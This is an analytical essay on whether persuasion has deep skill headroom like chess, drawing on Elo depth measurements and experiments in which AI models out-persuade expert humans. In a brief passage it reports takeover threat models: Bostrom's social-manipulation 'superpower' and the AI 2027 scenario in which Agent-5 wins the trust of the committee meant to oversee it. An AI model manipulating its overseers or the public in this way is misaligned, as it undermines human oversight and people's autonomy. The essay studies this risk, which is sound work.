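# Is persuasion a deep skill like chess, or does it have a low ceiling?

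## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Games differ in how much room they leave for skill. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, and an attentive child can learn to play that well in an afternoon. After that, the child can't improve. In chess, a beginner loses to a club player, the club player loses to the world champion, and the champion loses to programs that run on an ordinary phone. The stronger side wins almost every time at each of these steps, and there are many levels of skill in between.

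Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think or do by communicating with them. Some campaigners, trial lawyers and fundraisers seem to be better at it than others. Nobody has settled whether it resembles chess or tic-tac-toe. If it resembles chess, there could be persuaders far better than the best humans, who could win over people nobody can win over now. If it resembles tic-tac-toe, competent persuaders already do about as well as anyone could, and more intelligence would add very little.

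Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), posed the question this way in a forum post. He ranked domains by skill ceiling, with tic-tac-toe at the bottom, medicine and law fairly high, and mathematics and chess at the top. He tentatively put persuasion low because it takes place among people, who are unpredictable and push back.

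Those who disagree point out that people vary widely in charisma. Most people are susceptible to some persuader, even though no one persuader works on everyone, so an AI that combined the strengths of many persuaders might work on nearly everyone. A forum essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026), argues that Lenin and Bonaparte talked and schemed their way to power over whole nations, and that a more capable mind could do the same.

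The answer matters a good deal to people who forecast the effects of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that might help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, adds a route by which an AI might get there: one with strong AI research skills could use them to build its own social skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future told month by month, takes a similar step in its chapter for November 2027. Nobody has explicitly trained the AI system in that chapter, Agent-5, in office politics. Its general intelligence and speed of learning, together with the company's internal messages, still make it "better at internal corporate politics than any group of humans". It goes on to win the trust of the committee that is supposed to oversee it. (The scenario concedes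 that this was an easy audience, since the committee had more or less made up its mind months before.)

A very intelligent AI could be more persuasive than the best humans only if the skill has room for improvement. At tic-tac-toe, for example, no AI can beat a player who makes no mistakes. The *ceiling* of a domain is the best possible performance in it, and the *headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. A forecast of superhuman persuasion is therefore partly a claim that persuasion has headroom.

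### Three questions that people run together

The phrase "superhuman persuasion" does not help much. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, another forum post, complains that it is loosely defined and means different things to different people. At least three questions hide in it:

1. How much do human persuaders differ from one another?
2. How far above the best human could anyone go?
3. How large can any persuasive effect be, whoever produces it?

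In chess the first question has a clear answer, because players can be arranged on a *skill ladder*, a chain of performers from beginner to best in which each reliably beats the one below. A *rung* of the ladder is the gap at which the better performer wins 75% of contests, a convenient threshold for "reliably". Chess players have *Elo ratings*, which measure playing strength so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. One rung is about 191 Elo points. The *depth* of a domain is the number of rungs between a beginner and the best performer in a stated set. The set has to be stated because chess is deeper when the set includes machines.

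Depth among humans answers only the first question. Machines that beat the best human show that there was headroom and give a minimum for it. Neither fact bears on the third question, because a ladder ranks players by who beats whom and doesn't measure how much the winner achieves. A persuader who always moved people one point further than any rival on a hundred-point scale would win every contest, but might hardly change anyone's mind.

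A set of experiments shows how much the three answers can differ. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had thousands of people talk by text online with a human persuader or an AI model, and measured how far their opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to elite competitive debaters. Persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation in their effects of about 0.7 points, pooled across the groups. The differences between groups were larger. The average effect was 4.7 points for the crowd workers and 9.7 for debaters who had received extra coaching.

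The AI models averaged 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any single human was 9.9. The ceiling in that setting was therefore at least four points above that estimate, which is higher than someone who saw only the human results might well have guessed. (The 9.9 comes from a statistical model that pulls each person's score towards the group average, because a handful of conversations per person makes raw scores unreliable. The best human may be somewhat better than that.) On the third question, the effect was far from unlimited, and much of it faded. When the researchers went back to the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

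So in one study, humans within a group were about equally persuasive, an AI was clearly more persuasive than all of them, and the lasting change was small. Whether the study sounds alarming depends on which of these findings a person has in mind. Jack Clark reported an earlier version of the results in June 2026 in *Import AI 462*, his newsletter on AI research, under the heading "Superpersuasion". He concluded that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control AI can change society. He may be right, but the contest alone doesn't show it. Beating the experts answers the second question, but changing a society depends heavily on the third, as well as on how many people the AI talks to and how often.

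### What counts as persuasion

Some of the disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. People who write about "superpersuasion" sometimes include blackmail, bribery and drugs, while others mean only talking, and they can argue for a long time without noticing the difference. For the comparison with chess, it is useful to define persuasion fairly narrowly, as changing someone's belief, attitude or choice through communication, without force or payment. The *persuader* is the person or AI trying to make the change, and the *listener* is the person they are trying to persuade, even if the whole exchange is in writing.

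Definitions of persuasion usually exclude force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation, where coercion works through threats or "irresistible incentives" and exploitation takes advantage of someone's weak position. Ordinary payment is not coercion, but it must be excluded here too, since a rich man who speaks poorly can still buy a vote. Threats and bribes depend on resources that the persuader happens to hold, and the question here is about skill.

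Some familiar cases mix persuasion with other kinds of influence. A car dealer who describes a car's mileage is persuading the buyer, but knocking £500 off the price is payment. A doctor who warns a patient about smoking is persuading, because the harm comes from the cigarettes, not the doctor. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains influence in Washington partly by adjusting its advice, which would count as persuasion, and partly by trading favours between politicians, which would not.

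It is less clear whether lies count as persuasion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing one another, treats deception as separate because it requires different abilities. A deceiver must work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, counts deception as persuasion. It defines persuasion as any non-coercive influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around the person's capacity to reason, and deception as a special case of manipulation.

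The wider definition suits the evidence better. An experiment that records how far opinions moved doesn't show how much of the movement came from honest argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy." Listeners' judgments are little help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. A *claim* here is a statement made in a conversation that someone could fact-check. The drawback of the wider definition is that honest argument and lying may have different ceilings, and a single measurement mixes them.

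It is safer to judge a persuader's skill by the effect on the listener than by the techniques used. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

O*NET OnLine's *Persuasion*, an entry in the American government's database of occupations, ranks persuasion tasks by how demanding they are. It defines the skill as "persuading others to change their minds or behavior" and places soliciting donations for a charity at 28, convincing a supervisor to buy office equipment at 57, and changing a jury's opinion in a complex case at 85. The scale doesn't measure how much better one person can be than another at the same task, and that difference can be large even when the task is undemanding. When Hackenburg and colleagues had professional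 canvassers and an AI model raise money for a charity, a task near the bottom of the O*NET examples, the AI's effect on donations was more than three times as large as the canvassers'.

### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

A chess game ends with a result that both players accept. A conversation ends with a listener who may or may not have changed, and who may have been about to change anyway. Experimenters deal with this by comparing groups. In the main studies by Hackenburg and colleagues the procedure ran as follows:

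1. The listener rated agreement with a stance on British policy, on three items from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the average.
2. Software assigned the listener at random to a persuader or to a control group.
3. The listener had a text conversation. With a persuader this typically took about 14 minutes. Listeners in the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic that had nothing to do with politics.
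4. The listener rated the same stance again.

The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards, adjusted for where people started. Its unit is the percentage point (pp) on the 0 to 100 scale. Suppose both groups begin at 40, the listeners who met a persuader end at 52, and the control group ends at 43. The effect is 9 points. The listeners' other 3 points of change would have happened without any persuasion, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time they see a question. The experimenters can credit the 9 points to the persuader because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike on average.

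The choice of control group can change the measured effect a lot. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that the researchers had picked to favour one option. Such cards also persuade people, so the studies measured what a conversation with the AI adds to some one-sided reading. The same model would probably have scored higher against a chat about nothing in particular. The figures from the two projects are therefore not directly comparable.

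An average also doesn't show how the change is distributed. An effect of 10 points could mean that every listener moved by 10, or that one in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement and the rest didn't move. The scale also stops at 100, so a listener who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points, however good the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who started fairly low on the scale (at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among those who started fairly high (at the 75th). They suggest that a lack of room on the scale may be part of the reason. Some of the apparent limit on persuasion could therefore come from how agreement is measured.

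A persuader might change people's choices as well as their opinions. Experimenters need a different measure for choices, such as the share of a £1 bonus that a listener gives away. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour could be uncorrelated.

Comparing two persuaders requires two more quantities. One is *throughput*, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time. The debaters in these experiments averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI models produced 294 words almost at once, so a contest between them partly measured speed. The other is *conversation noise* (σ), the standard deviation of the part of listeners' final opinions that neither their starting opinion nor the identity of the persuader explains. Two listeners can start with the same opinion, talk to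 the same persuader and end with very different opinions, because one was tired or had a relative in the trade. If σ is large compared with the difference between two persuaders' average effects, the weaker persuader will often do better by chance, and the two may be much less than one rung apart.

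## How the depth of a game is measured

The rung comes from chess, where federations have rated players for decades and anyone can use two players' ratings to calculate how often one should beat the other. Several people have used such ratings to count the rungs in other games too. Their counts differ, sometimes widely, mostly because they made different choices about how to measure. Anyone measuring persuasion would face the same choices.

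### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American, devised the rating system around 1960. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 could therefore mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws. A few examples show how the formula works:

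- For a gap of 70 points, 10^(−70/400) is about 0.668, and 1/1.668 is about 0.60.
- For a gap of 191 points, 10^(−191/400) is about 0.333, and 1/1.333 is about 0.75. This is one rung.
- For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. The weaker player can hope for about two draws in a hundred games.

Chess players usually round the rung up to 200 points, which gives an expected score of 76%.

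The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master who studies chess ratings, derives it that way in his notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024*. Suppose Ann beats an average opponent with odds of 6 to 1, and Beth beats the same opponent with odds of 2 to 1. The natural guess for Ann's odds against Beth is 6 divided by 2, or 3 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. A rating is in effect the logarithm of a player's odds, scaled so that a tenfold change in the odds corresponds to 400 points.

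Each rung multiplies the odds of winning by three. If Ann is one rung above Beth and Beth is one rung above Clare, Ann should beat Clare with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The rule that odds multiply is an assumption about the game, and real results can contradict it.

A rating means nothing on its own. A federation starts its players at an arbitrary number and, after each game, adds K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant the federation chooses. If K is 20, a player whose expected score was 0.75 and who lost drops 15 points. Elo himself didn't claim much precision for the method, which he compared to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick on a swaying rope.

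### Counting the rungs

Bill Robertie, who writes about backgammon, used ratings to compare whole games in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). People often ask what percentage of backgammon is skill and what percentage is luck. Robertie thought this a bad question, because he couldn't see how any experiment would show that 80% was a better answer than 90%. He proposed counting levels instead:

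1. Take the best player in the world.
2. Find someone whom the best player beats 75% of the time. The gap between them is one step.
3. Find someone whom this second player beats 75% of the time. That is another step.
4. Carry on down to an absolute beginner, and count the steps.

The result, which he calls a complexity number, is the depth of the game among humans. For chess he gets 14, because the best players are rated about 2800, a complete beginner is theoretically rated about zero, and each step is 200 points. He gives 40 for Go, 10 for Scrabble, and 8 each for backgammon, checkers and no-limit hold'em poker.

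Robertie admits that most of these numbers are guesses. The backgammon ratings he used didn't reach down to beginners, so he extrapolated. Of the games on his list, he has real experience only with chess, backgammon and hold'em. Even in chess, the beginner's level is hard to place. Regan rates an adult beginner at about 600, which leaves 11 steps to the champion, but some children start below 100.

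In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015), Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues define depth in almost the same way, except that each player has to beat the next only 60% of the time. They also propose a measure that needs no threshold, the difference in Elo rating between the best and worst players in a set. If there is a player at every level in between, dividing this difference by 70 gives the number of 60% steps.

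| Game | Robertie (75% steps) | Cauwet and colleagues (60% steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Go, full board | 40 | at least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | at least 16 |
| Go, 9×9 board | – | at least 14 |
| Chinese chess | – | at least 14 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | – | at least 11 |
| Scrabble | 10 | – |
| Checkers | 8 | at least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | at least 4 |
| Magic: The Gathering | – | at least 3 |
| Poker | 8 (no-limit hold'em) | at least 1 |

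A 75% step is about 2.7 times as wide as a 60% step, so the figures on the right should be about 2.7 times those on the left. No game in the table has this ratio. Chess, for example, should have about 40 steps at the 60% threshold (2,800 divided by 70).

The main reason seems to be that Cauwet and colleagues collected their figures from several places and didn't convert them all to the same step size. Their 8 for checkers is Robertie's number, although his steps are wider than theirs. For Go on the small 9×9 board, they report 14 steps, but their own formula would give 31 for the range of about 2,200 points they start from.

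Cauwet and colleagues did convert the count for Go on the full board. They took a count based on European Go ratings, which found 13 classes of player with a 75% threshold between them, and multiplied it by 2.7 to get 35. They thought this was probably too low, because the count used only whole ranks, and settled on 40. Robertie also gives 40, but his steps are nearly three times as wide, so the two estimates contradict each other. Robertie gives no working for Go, and the European count is probably the better guide. By that count, Go and chess are about equally deep among humans, with about 13 levels for Go and 14 for chess, so the ratings don't support the common belief that Go is far deeper.

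Cauwet and colleagues also tested whether odds multiply from one step to the next. If they did, adding up the gaps between neighbouring players would give the same range as a direct contest between the strongest and the weakest. The two results differed in experiments with game-playing programs, so the researchers concluded that the Elo model describes large gaps poorly and recommended adding up the small ones. A claim that one player is ten rungs above another is therefore safest when there are real players in between.

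### Which players, and what counts as a contest

The number of rungs depends heavily on who is included. Regan notes that National Football League teams span only about two rungs, with ratings from about 1300 to just over 1700. The league contains no beginners, so this narrow range understates the depth of American football. An experiment that recruited only competent persuaders would have the same problem.

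A badly chosen set of players can also make a game look absurdly deep. Cauwet and colleagues describe an imaginary family of Go players, each with a number. Each player uses its opening moves to encode its number on the board, then reads its opponent's number and resigns if the opponent ranks higher. Every player therefore beats all those ranked below it, and the ranking can have an astronomical number of levels even though all the players are terrible at Go. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense without some restriction on the players.

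Ratings can also change without any change in skill. In March 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, raised all ratings between 1000 and 2000 because its statistician Jeff Sonas had found that they predicted results badly. A rating of 1000 became 1400, and 1900 became 1940. The gap between players who had been rated 1000 and those rated 2000 shrank from about five rungs to about three.

The measured depth of a game also depends on what counts as one contest. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a forum post, illustrates this with two invented games. In deca-chess, two people play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more of them wins. In coin-chess, they toss a three-sided coin. One side gives the win to the first player, another gives it to the second, and on the third they play chess to decide the winner. Both games require exactly the same knowledge as chess, but their depths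 are very different.

If every game has a winner, a player who wins 61% of single games will win about 75% of ten-game matches, counting a tied match as half a win. A 75% score therefore takes a gap of about 76 rating points in deca-chess, compared with 191 in chess, so deca-chess has about two and a half times as many rungs. At coin-chess, even a grandmaster playing a beginner wins only two-thirds of the time, so the game has no rungs with a 75% threshold. With a 60% threshold it has about eleven, because a player needs to score 80% at chess to score 60% at coin-chess, and an 80% score at chess takes a gap of about 241 points. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a game with a lot of luck appears to involve any skill.

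Backgammon players face this problem in practice, because dice decide many individual games. They play matches to an agreed number of points, and most online sites use a version of Elo's formula that takes the length of the match into account:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

N is the number of points needed to win. A player who is 200 points stronger wins 56% of one-point matches, 67% of nine-point matches and 76% of 25-point matches. The square root appears because luck partly cancels out over a long match. The advantage from skill grows in proportion to N, while the typical swing from luck grows only in proportion to √N.

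Robertie dealt with the choice by making every contest last four to five hours, like a tournament game of chess. For backgammon this meant a 25-point match, the length at which the formula above is identical to the one for chess. For Scrabble he suggested the best of five games. The rule is sensible, but the measured depth depends on it. According to the formula, backgammon's eight rungs would become 16 in matches to 100 points, more than he gives for chess, and only 1.6 in matches to one point.

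Those 1.6 rungs equal about four steps at the 60% threshold, the figure Cauwet and colleagues give for backgammon. They don't state how long their contests were, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But short contests would explain why backgammon and poker come out so much lower in their table than in Robertie's.

### Depth without skill, and some attempted repairs

One reply to the forum post pointed out that the deepest game of all would be a contest over who is taller, which would have about seven billion levels if height were measured accurately enough. Cauwet and colleagues give similar examples, such as who was born first. Nobody can practise being tall, and a tall person has no technique for others to learn. Having many levels therefore shows that people differ in some stable way that affects the result, but that difference may or may not be a skill.

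The forum post proposes to measure depth in steps of effort. Everyone in a tournament would play some matches half-heartedly and others as hard as they could, with enough rounds in each match to rule out luck. The gap between half-hearted and best play would be one step, and the game's depth would be the number of steps between the worst player and the best. Chess, deca-chess and coin-chess would then be equally deep, as they should be. But the proposal makes the problem of height worse. Trying harder doesn't make anyone taller, so the step is zero and the depth is infinite. The post's author accepted the objection and doubted that it could be fixed while still treating depth as a number of distinguishable levels. It would also be hard to ensure that two people told to play half-heartedly reduced their effort by the same amount.

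The post also suggests measuring how a program's rating rises as it gets more computing power. In a deep game, the rating should keep rising for longer. This method would give height a depth of zero, and it is easy to use with programs, but the result depends on the program.

Cauwet and colleagues compared 15 versions of one program, which played out between 50 and 750 trial continuations before each move. At 9×9 Go, the five weakest versions spanned 253 rating points and all 15 spanned only 349, so extra computation soon stopped helping much. At Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping a single stone alive, the five weakest spanned 275 points and all 15 spanned 1,382. A few large jumps between neighbouring versions produced much of that increase, and the researchers call the comparison unstable. Other programs have gone far beyond the best human players at ordinary Go, so the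 narrow range found here doesn't show that the game has little depth.

Another way to measure depth is to look at the strategies players can learn. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2018) describes the "strategy ladder", an idea from Frank Lantz and colleagues, who imagine plotting a game's strategies by complexity. Some games have a simple winning strategy, and players have nothing left to learn once they find it. In others, all the useful strategies are so difficult that players never get started. An interesting game has simple strategies that a beginner can see at once, and harder ones that players can learn with practice.

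This measure is closer to what people mean by a deep skill, and it excludes height because being tall involves nothing to learn. It also allows for a skill with a high ceiling that people have no practical way to reach, which a count of existing players would miss. But the strategies are hard to count. Browne suggests counting the patterns of pieces that a program learns to use, or comparing the win rates of programs of varying strength, though the second method again relies on counting who beats whom.

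### Skill that goes round in circles

A ladder makes sense only if skill is *transitive*, meaning that if Ann beats Beth and Beth beats Clare, then Ann beats Clare. Rock-paper-scissors has a *cycle* instead, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Three people who each always played a different one of these would end up with equal Elo ratings, even though the result of every game between them was certain. The definition used by Cauwet and colleagues requires only that each player beats the next, so it would count these three as a chain even though the player at the bottom would always beat the player at the top.

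Real games contain both kinds of structure. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that they combine in the shape of a spinning top, where height is transitive strength and the width at each height is the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. There is little cycling among very bad strategies, because they lose to nearly everything. There is a lot in the middle, because many styles of play do well against some opponents and badly against others. Cycling decreases again near the top, because the strongest strategies have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

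Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses players that identify themselves in code, much like Cauwet and colleagues' numbered players, so no human would play these strategies. The same construction allows for a cycle of only 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe.

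The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, which the researchers tested on nine real games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of them, they created about a thousand artificial players of different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and worked out how each did against every other. (For StarCraft II, a computer war game, the players came from an existing AI system.) All nine games had the shape of a spinning top, but some games invented for study did not. In Blotto, for example, the groups of strategies that counter one another keep growing as play improves. The test covered a very small fraction of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567, but it suggests that ratings work best for the strongest players in the games people choose to play. Persuasion may not be like this, because the persuader who does best with one kind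 of listener might do badly with another.

### How far chess goes above the best humans

Magnus Carlsen was rated 2804 on the FIDE list for December 2026 and was the only player above 2800, according to the Bulgarian sports site Sportal.bg (*Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*). The best chess programs, known as engines, are rated over 3600, according to Regan's University at Buffalo notes. The difference is about 800 points, or four rungs. If the formula holds over so large a gap, Carlsen would get about one draw in every fifty games against them.

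The two ratings come from different pools, however. Humans are rated on games against humans and engines on games against engines, so a point in one pool may not equal a point in the other. Ratings also differ between engine lists. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post, Regan noted that the TCEC championship rated the engine Stockfish at 3226, while the CCRL list had a version of it above 3400. He thought the TCEC figures were closer to the human scale. The lead of four rungs could easily be one rung too high.

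The same post compares chess with Go and shogi. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, reached a rating more than 1,500 points above the best humans, or about eight rungs. Its successor AlphaZero had a similar lead at shogi, but its lead at chess was less than 700 points. Regan attributes the difference to draws, which are common in chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a gap of only 100 points, or about half a rung.

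Draws also suggest that chess has a ceiling not far above the engines. Most experts believe that a game played perfectly by both sides ends in a draw. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues from this that no player will ever be rated much above 4000 Elo. He thinks a player at about that level could steer any game to a draw, so no opponent could do better. The figure of 4000 is his own estimate, which he doesn't support with a calculation.

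Regan has tried to estimate a perfect player's rating by asking how often a strong player would avoid losing to one. In *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012), he considered Viswanathan Anand, then world champion. If Anand could draw just two games in a hundred, he would score 1%, and the perfect player could be no more than about 800 points above him, at roughly 3600. In 2017 Regan supposed that a top engine, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, could score 10 to 15% against any opponent, which put the limit at 3500 or 3600. In his University at Buffalo notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he thought it plausible that the best engines could score 25%, which would mean that no player could be more than about 200 points above them. He now puts the limit between 3500 and 4000.

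This argument relies on an assumed score that nobody can test, because the perfect opponent doesn't exist. Peter Gerdes, a reader of the 2017 post, objected that an unlimited player would not only avoid mistakes but could also work out which positions a particular engine handles badly and steer the game towards them. Regan adds the randomness for this reason, to make the engine harder to predict, but nobody knows how much it would help against such an opponent.

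Another method doesn't need an imaginary match. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) judged players by the quality of their moves, using an engine to evaluate the alternatives, and found that quality rose smoothly with rating. Extending this trend to zero errors should give the rating of perfect play. When Regan tried this with newer data, one measure of error gave 3193, below the ratings of existing engines. Another measure, how often players choose the engine's top-ranked move, gave more than 5000. He warns against trusting any such estimate above 3100 without further evidence, because the engine evaluating the moves plays at only about 3100 to 3200 in the time he allows it.

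If Regan's range is right, perfect play is at most about 1,200 points, or a little over six rungs, above Carlsen, and engines are already about four rungs above him. Humans would then have covered at least two-thirds of the distance from a beginner to perfect play. Skills that are equally deep among humans can still differ a great deal in headroom. Human players span about as many rungs in Go as in chess, but by 2017 a Go program was already about eight rungs above the best of them.

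## What makes a domain deep, and whether changing minds is like that

A game can be deep among humans and still leave its best player almost no room to improve. Checkers has eight rungs between a beginner and the champion, by Robertie's count. Marion Tinsley, the champion for decades, lost only three of his thousands of competitive games between 1950 and 1992, according to Discover's *How human brains outwit supercomputers*. In his second championship match against Chinook, a program by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, Tinsley was already ill and withdrew after six games, all of them draws. Schaeffer thought Tinsley was about as close to perfect as a human could be. Schaeffer was in a good position to judge, because he solved the game 13 years after the match.

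Knowing why people differ at a skill may therefore be little help in predicting how far anyone could surpass the best of them. Chess and Go have several features that help explain why they have so many levels of skill, and persuasion has only some of these. Some of the features affect how widely people differ, some affect how far the best people could be surpassed, and a few affect both.

### Small advantages that add up

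A game of chess often lasts about 40 moves a side, and each move changes what is possible later. An extra pawn on move 15 rarely wins the game at once, but it may have become a queen by move 50. A slightly better player gets dozens of chances to gain a little and usually keeps the gains. Even if the moves were independent, going from 6 moves to 40 would make the better player's advantage stand out about 2.6 times as clearly, by the same square-root rule as in backgammon matches.

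The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied had a median of six turns, where a turn is one message from the listener and one reply. The turns build on each other, because a persuader can learn early why the listener objects and use that later. But with so few turns, a small difference in skill has little time to grow.

People who think persuasion is deep can argue that a 14-minute chat is too short to show it. A lobbyist or a religious recruiter may work on the same person for months, which allows for far more moves than a game of chess. But gains in persuasion tend to fade, whereas a captured pawn stays captured. The AI models' effect on opinions had mostly gone when the researchers checked again some months later.

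How far repeated conversations can move a listener depends heavily on how fast the effect fades. Suppose each conversation moves a listener by 10 points, and half of the accumulated change fades before the next one. The listener is 10 points up after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and the total never passes 20. If only a tenth faded each time, the limit would be 100 points, the whole scale. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

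### Chance in the result

Luck shortens a ladder, because the weaker side wins more often. *Ludometrics* (2018) suggests that a chain with 60% steps would contain 10 to 15 players for chess but only two or three for Yahtzee, a dice game. (Official ratings imply a longer chain for chess, which makes the contrast even greater.)

A game can involve a lot of luck and still separate good players from bad ones. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports a test in which Duersch and colleagues replaced half the results of real chess games with coin flips. By their measure, this altered version of chess still involved more skill than Skat, a German card game, which ranked about level with backgammon and above poker.

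Gietelink Oldenziel thinks persuasion has a low ceiling mainly because of noise. He argues that deep domains usually have clear rules, an objective measure of success and little randomness, and that social life has none of these. He adds that most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, so it is hard to tell their talent from their luck.

One kind of noise, conversation noise, can hide the difference between two persuaders in a single conversation. But it averages out over thousands of conversations, and a party that talks to a million voters cares about the average. Conversation noise reduces the number of skill levels that one conversation can reveal, but it doesn't lower the ceiling.

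The other kind of noise is unpredictability. If nobody could tell which words would move a particular listener, choosing them carefully wouldn't help, just as careful thought doesn't help anyone pick a number at roulette. This kind of noise would lower the ceiling on skill, and the sceptics' argument depends on it.

In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor apply this to persuasion and to forecasting world events. They think trained humans are already close to the limit in both, because some error is unavoidable. Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests,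 so an AI that changes opinions about British policy doesn't refute it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a forum post written in reply, objects that we can't judge how predictable the world is by how well we understand it. Human efforts to predict protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The post also cites David Levy, a chess master who won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. In 1996, he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later.

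These examples show that experts can badly underestimate headroom, but not that every field has it, because the post's examples come from fields where machines did turn out to have it. Forecasting may prove a better test, because Narayanan and Kapoor named it in advance. The post cites a Forecasting Research Institute projection that AI models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

### Feedback

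Chess players know the result as soon as the game ends, and an engine can show them which move was the mistake. Persuaders often don't find out whether they succeeded. A listener may agree out of politeness, or return to their old view a week later.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even the elite debaters, who had competed for nearly nine years on average, at first had no information about how far they had moved their listeners. The ordinary people who qualified through a tournament learned only whether they had reached the next round. Some persuaders get better feedback. A street fundraiser sees at once whether a passer-by signs up, but may never learn which sentence persuaded them.

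Poor feedback should keep human persuaders at similar levels of skill, since nobody can find out what works and become much better than the rest. It should also leave the best of them well below the ceiling. So small differences between persuaders could mean that they have all mastered persuasion, as competent tic-tac-toe players have mastered their game, or that they are all still bad at it, like people who learned the rules of Go this morning.

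One way to test whether people lack only feedback is to give them feedback and see whether they improve. When the researchers gave the debaters eight hours of coaching, the gain was small enough that it could have been chance. That is some evidence against the idea that feedback was all they lacked, though eight hours of coaching wouldn't make anyone a strong Go player either.

### Fixed rules and unlimited practice

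AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself within days, without human opponents, because the rules of Go are fixed and a computer can apply them. An AI that practised persuasion would need someone to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues took about seven months to run their four studies, which produced just under 19,000 conversations.

An AI could also practise on other AI models standing in for people, but they are not very good substitutes. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) put AI models and people through the same four decisions and found that no single model predicted the human choices well. Each model's choices varied too little from one run to the next. Averaging over several models helped, but many differences from the human choices remained. A program that trained on these substitutes might become very good at persuading AI models without becoming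 as good at persuading people.

The rules of persuasion also change as people learn. A scam that works well this year may fail next year because many people have heard of it. Chess players learn to answer new openings too, but the rules of chess stay the same.

These obstacles make it hard for a persuader to improve, but they don't show that persuasion has a low ceiling. They may also be temporary. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some of those conversations must end with the person saying that they have changed their mind. A company that collected such cases would have far more feedback than any human persuader has ever had. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly to protect privacy and partly because transcripts labeled with how much each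 listener's views changed could be used to train persuasive models.

### An opponent who has to keep playing

Gietelink Oldenziel also argues that the ceiling is low because people resist attempts to persuade them. But chess players resist each other as hard as they can, and much of the depth of chess comes from this, because players need better attacks to beat better defences, and then better defences to stop those attacks.

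Resistance makes a game shallow only when the defence is both simple and complete. Tic-tac-toe has a defence like this, and anyone can learn it. A listener may have one too. They can end the conversation, ignore the message, or decide in advance to believe nothing strangers tell them. This takes no skill, and the persuader's cleverness makes no difference once the listener has gone. Chess has no such defence, because a player who walks away from the board loses.

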